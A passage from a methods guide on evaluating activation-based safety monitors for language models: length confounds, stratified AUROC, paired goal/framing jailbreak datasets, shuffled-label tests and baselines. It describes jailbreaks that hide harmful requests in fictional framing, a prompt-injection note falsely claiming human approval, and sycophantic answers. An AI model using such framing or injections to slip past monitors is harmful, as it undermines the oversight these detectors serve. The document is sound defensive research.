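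A real signal can also be hard to see in the raw AUROC. If a detector always scores long prompts above short ones and has an AUROC of $W$ within each length group, its raw AUROC is $0.64 + 0.32\,W$. A large improvement in $W$, from 0.5 to 0.8, would raise the raw AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.90.

Researchers can either match the classes by length or stratify them. Matching discards prompts until both classes have the same mix of lengths. With 100 prompts in each class, only 20 long and 20 short prompts from each would remain, 80 of the original 200. Stratifying keeps every prompt but counts only the pairs within the same length group, here 32% of all pairs.

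Stratifying by length and matching on length can give different answers. If a detector separates safe from unsafe prompts perfectly within each length group but scores every long prompt above every short one, its stratified AUROC is 1.0. On a matched set where half of each class is long, its AUROC is 0.75, because short unsafe prompts score below long safe ones. The stratified figure is better evidence of a safety signal, while the matched figure is closer to what an operator would get with a single alarm threshold for all lengths.

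### Length-controlled AUROC

Two length groups are too coarse for most benchmarks, since a group of "long" prompts might range from 300 to 3,000 tokens, and length can still affect detector scores within that range. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) presents a finer method, called length-controlled AUROC, for testing detectors that use a model's attention patterns to find hallucinations, or false statements. The paper measures length as the number of tokens in the response, but the same steps work for prompts.

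1. Sort the examples by length and divide them into bins with equal numbers of examples. Use the smallest number of bins for which every bin has at least 25 positive-negative pairs and the rank correlation between score and length is below 0.10 in every bin.
2. Within each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length. Replace each score $s_i$ with its distance from the line, $r_i = s_i - \hat s_i$.
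3. Compute the AUROC of these residuals in each bin.
4. Average the results, weighting each bin by its number of positive-negative pairs:

$$\text{AUROC}_{LC} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_{+,b}\,n_{-,b}}{\sum_{b'} n_{+,b'}\,n_{-,b'}}$$

The weights favor bins in which both classes are common. Suppose three bins of 100 examples have 5, 50 and 95 positives. They contain 475, 2,500 and 475 positive-negative pairs, so the middle bin gets 72% of the weight. If its AUROC is 0.80 and the others are at 0.50, the weighted average is 0.72. Binning provides most of the control in this method, because a correlation below 0.10 leaves the regression little to remove.

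Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, three sets of true and false answers. Controlling for length reduced these AUROCs to about 0.50 by construction. It also lowered the detectors' AUROCs by up to 0.28. The AUROC of hidden-state features fell by about 0.09, while that of output entropy hardly changed. The main attention features still had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 in many tests, so they contained information beyond length.

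The method is weakest where length is most misleading. In HaluEval, the share of false answers rises from a few percent in the shortest quarter to about 99% in the longest, so nearly all the useful pairs come from answers of medium length. Dahlem and colleagues describe their HaluEval results, which show the strongest signals, as the most confounded of the three. If the lengths don't overlap at all, as in CoSafe, there are no pairs to compare. The minimum of 25 pairs is also low, since five positives and five negatives would satisfy it. With so few examples, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of 0.19.

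Dahlem and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, because a feature may be high for false answers in one dataset and low in another. Doing this for a safety detector would be a mistake. On pure noise, the larger value averages about 0.53 with 100 examples per class. Reporting it would also have turned the below-chance AUROC of 0.348 that Nikolenko and colleagues found on well-matched benign prompts into 0.652. Dahlem and colleagues state that their figures measure whether a signal exists, and that a working detector would need 50 to 100 labeled examples to set its direction and threshold.

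### What matching and regression can remove

Matching changes the population as well as the sample size. In Saghir's spam task, only 30% of the valid inputs remained. Stratification keeps all the prompts but changes how much each kind counts. In the earlier example with 100 prompts per class, the long and short groups each contain 1,600 unsafe-safe pairs. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 on long prompts and 0.90 on short ones, the pair-weighted average is 0.75. But 80% of the unsafe prompts are long, so weighting by each group's share of the unsafe prompts gives only 0.66. The AUROC for each length group is more informative than either average.

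Regression can remove a real signal that happens to correlate with length. Suppose a score depends only on harm, and the average unsafe prompt scores $\delta$ higher than the average safe one. Let $y$ be 1 for unsafe prompts and 0 for safe ones, and let $\ell$ be length. If unsafe prompts are longer, a line fitted to all the prompts has a slope of $\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\ell)/\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, although length has no effect of its own on the score. The average lengths of the two classes differ by $\mathrm{Cov}(y,\ell)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Multiplying the slope by this difference gives the part of the gap that the regression removes, so the remaining gap is

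$$\delta\,(1 - r^2)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between label and length. At $r$ = 0.70, the value in HaluEval, a regression over the whole dataset would remove 49% of a real gap. Dividing the data into bins first reduces the loss, because label and length are less correlated within a narrow range of lengths. Fitting the line only to safe prompts is another option, since the line then can't absorb the difference between the classes. It works badly, however, at lengths where safe prompts are rare.

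### Varying the goal and the framing separately

Prompts matched on length can still differ in topic, style and template. A paired design controls for these differences by changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest. For jailbreaks, the natural parts are the goal (what the user asks for) and the framing (how the request presents it). *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses GoalFrameBench, a dataset that varies both.

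Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and benign prompts, giving each one new goals in the same framing and new framings for the same goal. For example, a guide to cheating in online exams might become a scene in a movie script. This produced 5,286 prompts, and adding the goals without any framing brought the total to 6,269. The set contains 86,824 pairs with the same goal and different framings, and 89,419 with the same framing and different goals.

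A design like this shows which part of the prompt a detector responds to. Suppose a detector gives these average scores:

| | Jailbreak framing | Plain framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | 8 | 3 |
| Harmless goal | 7 | 2 |

The usual benchmark compares framed harmful requests with plain harmless ones, and their scores differ by 6 points. Changing only the goal accounts for 1 of those points, and changing only the framing accounts for the other 5. Any threshold low enough to flag a plain harmful request would therefore also flag a harmless request in a movie script.

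Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator wants to find. FrameShield, the detector that Farzam and colleagues propose, is designed to look for unusual framing, because disguising a request suggests an attack. They trained a small network to split each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector, then measured how far a new prompt's framing vector lies from those of benign prompts. On GoalFrameBench, FrameShield classified 58% to 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model and layer. JBShield, a competing activation-based detector, classified 59% to 75% correctly.

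The vectors only partly separated goal from framing. On Llama-3-8B, a prompt's framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vectors, but its goal explained 18%. In the goal vectors, the goal explained 37% of the variance and the framing 18%. Farzam and colleagues did not aim for complete separation, since not every framing makes sense with every goal. The same limit applies to the prompts, because rewriting a prompt to change its goal often means changing some of its framing.

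Paired designs can introduce their own shortcuts. A model that writes all the variants may phrase harmful and harmless goals differently, as may have happened in Schwarz's matched pairs. A new framing also usually changes the number of tokens. For example, a bare goal is much shorter than the same goal inside a story, so the length-only baseline is still necessary. All variants of a goal also need to be in the same split, either training or test, or the detector can recognize a test prompt's goal from training.

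### Normalized activations and shuffled labels

Testing a detector on hidden states with and without normalization shows whether it needs the norm. Kazei's refusal probe was 89.4% accurate on hidden states taken after the model's final normalization. A probe trained on the states just before that step was 88.9% accurate, so norm differences can't explain the result. The two probes may still measure different things, since the cosine between their directions was only 0.49. When Kazei pushed hidden states along each direction, the post-normalization direction changed the first word of the answer to that of a refusal in 92% of cases, compared with 41% for the pre-normalization direction.

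If AUROC drops after normalization, the detector may have relied on an artifact, or normalization may have discarded real information. Checking the norm-only baseline within length groups can help distinguish the two.

When length separates the classes, the standard test with shuffled labels cannot distinguish a safety signal from a length artifact. In the earlier example with long and short prompts, shuffling all the labels breaks the link between label and length, so the AUROC falls to about 0.50. A detector that uses only length would therefore look highly significant at 0.80. If the researcher instead shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, 80% of the "unsafe" prompts are still long, and the same detector averages 0.80 on the shuffled data. With 100 prompts per class, the shuffled AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.016. An AUROC of 0.80 on the real labels is therefore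 what length alone would produce, while 0.85 would be about three standard deviations higher.

Choosing a null model, such as random steps or shuffled layers for a trajectory, also requires deciding which explanation counts as an artifact. Dahlem and colleagues measured conductance, which is low when attention between two parts of a text has to pass through a bottleneck. They compared each attention pattern with random patterns in which every token received the same total attention as in the original. After this correction, conductance had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57, so it had mostly reflected which tokens receive attention. Another measure, based on the singular values of the attention pattern, still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. Dahlem and colleagues argue that this does not discredit conductance, because attention concentrated on a few tokens causes the bottleneck, so correcting for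 it removes the mechanism itself.

### New datasets and settings chosen in advance

Even when prompts are matched for length, a detector may still detect which dataset a prompt came from. Testing it on datasets that were entirely absent from training helps control for this. On such datasets, the AUROC of Fomin's near-perfect probes fell to between 0.83 and 0.92. Kazei did a similar test with three sets of factual questions, training a probe for correct answers on one set and applying it to the others without retraining. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's accuracy beat always predicting the more common class by an average of 18.9 points on the set it was trained on and 15.2 points on the others, so 81% of the lead carried over. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy on the other sets was below this baseline.

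A probe can have low accuracy on a new dataset because it ranks the examples poorly or because its threshold is in the wrong place. Kazei's figures are accuracies, so the Qwen and Gemma probes might rank the new questions better than those figures suggest. Reporting the AUROC as well would show whether the ranking or the threshold failed. A good result can also mislead if the new dataset resembles one in the training data.

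The researcher should choose the layer, the pooling rule and the alarm threshold before seeing any test results. Farzam and colleagues chose FrameShield's layer using a separate set of prompts, taking the layer with the largest standardized gap between benign and harmful prompts. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile for benign prompts. They also tested a version that always uses the last layer.

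| Model | Last layer | Layer chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 76% |

Choosing a layer in advance helped on the first two models and lowered accuracy on the others. Farzam and colleagues attribute the drop to trouble training their network at some layers. They report results with and without this choice, so readers can see both effects. Reporting only the better result for each model would amount to choosing the layer on the test data.

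Choosing the best layer also affects comparisons with a baseline. Kazei compared the best of 29 probe layers with the best of four text-only classifiers, so the probe would have a small lead even without any signal. Tests with shuffled labels showed that leads of about 1 point should not count as evidence.

### The increment over the best baseline

The most useful result is how much the detector adds to the best simple baseline, with a confidence interval. One way to calculate this is to subtract the baseline's AUROC from the detector's. The other is to train a classifier on both the baseline's features and the detector's score, then subtract the baseline's AUROC from the classifier's.

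A detector can add a lot to a baseline without outperforming it. Suppose a token counter and a detector each have an AUROC of 0.80, with normally distributed scores that are independent within each class. The difference between their AUROCs is zero, but the best combination of the two has an AUROC of about 0.88. Dahlem and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. A measure of how asymmetric the attention pattern is had a length-controlled AUROC of only 0.539 on its own, but adding it to their other features raised the combined AUROC by 0.025 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.034). Adding the measure gave a clear improvement in five of 15 other tests.

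To compute the interval, a researcher can resample the test prompts with replacement, compute both AUROCs on that sample, record the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences. Using the same prompts for both methods matters because a hard sample usually lowers both scores. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.013. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.028 and could hide a real improvement.

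The sampling unit should be whatever is independent, such as the conversation or the original request. Dahlem and colleagues estimated the share of attention patterns with conductance below a threshold, using about 7,200 patterns from at most 50 texts. Treating every pattern as independent gave an interval of about 0.6 percentage points either way. Resampling whole texts widened it to as much as 4 points.

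Kazei's results show the same problem with a different method. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe for correct answers beat the best text-only baseline by 11.4 points on older questions and by 12.3 points on the obscure ones among them. Both leads stayed above zero in 30 random subsamples with equal classes, but became consistent with zero when Kazei resampled the questions themselves. On two larger sets of questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the leads were 24.9 and 21.3 points, and at least 19 points in every subsample. These larger leads are strong evidence that Llama's hidden states contain information about correctness that simple text features miss.

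### What a model's own activations add

A text-only baseline is usually a much simpler classifier than a probe, so the two differ in more than their input. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by using the same model and the same type of detector throughout. They compare a detector that reads hidden states from the run in which the model acted with one that reads hidden states from a second run, in which the model re-reads the conversation.

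The experiments used two tasks in which a model chooses between two answers. In the sycophancy task, a user describes a personal conflict, hints at a verdict and asks who was in the wrong. In the prompt injection task, the model decides whether to accept a code change, and an injected note claims that a human has already approved it. The detector runs only on cases in which the model gave the suggested answer, and predicts whether the model would have answered differently without the suggestion. It consists of small trainable additions to the model's weights, which switch on only after the conversation ends, so they can't affect the hidden states they read.

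Oldfield and colleagues trained separate detectors on three altered versions of each conversation. One paraphrased the user's text, one kept the words but put the whole conversation into a single user message, and one only added an opening notice that the conversation was a replay. A simpler baseline used only the model's confidence in its original answer. The table shows how much AUROC increases when a detector reads the original hidden states instead of using each of these alternatives. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

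| Task and model | Over paraphrase | Over single message | Over replay notice | Over answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | 0.067 | 0.004* | 0.005* | 0.043 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | 0.102 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3-14B | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.385 |
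| Prompt injection, Gemma-4-12B | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.009 | −0.024* |

The conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. For prompt injection on Qwen3-14B, the original hidden states seem far more valuable than answer confidence but only slightly more valuable than a replay. The paraphrase is also a weak baseline in most rows, because it changes the words the model responded to. Compared with the versions that kept the original words, the gain on the sycophancy task was between 0.004 and 0.022.

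These small gains are better evidence than many larger ones. Every conversation appears in both conditions with the same label, so both detectors can use any difference in length or topic between the classes. The sycophancy detectors were also already close to the maximum. On Qwen3-32B, the original hidden states raised the AUROC from about 0.96 to 0.97, which removed roughly a third of the remaining ranking errors.

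The gain was often larger when the paraphrase changed the label, meaning that a different wording would have changed the model's answer without the hint. Answer confidence had an AUROC up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. Original hidden states also helped predict whether the hint would change the model's answer when the detector had no data from the model reading the hint.

The intervals come from five training runs on different splits of the same data, so they may understate how much the gains would vary on new data. Oldfield and colleagues used trained additions that can read the whole conversation at every layer, and a linear probe on one layer might gain more or less. The comparison also measures what the original run adds to a re-reading by the same model. Measuring what hidden states add to a separate text classifier would require another test.

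### A reporting checklist

A paper that proposes an activation-based detector should report:

1. The source of every dataset, with the distribution of token or turn counts in each class.
2. AUROCs for length-only, norm-only and text-only baselines on the same test prompts.
3. The AUROC within each length group, the number of unsafe and safe prompts in each, and the share of data that any matching discarded.
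4. Results with and without normalization.
5. The score on labels shuffled within length groups, with the full training and layer search repeated, and a suitable null model for any trajectory statistic.
6. The AUROC on each dataset that was absent from training, and results on harmful and harmless requests with the same topic or framing.
7. How the researchers chose the layer, pooling rule and threshold, and on which data.
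8. The share of unsafe inputs caught and the actual false-alarm rate at that threshold.
9. The increase over the best baseline, alone and in combination, with an interval that resamples independent units.
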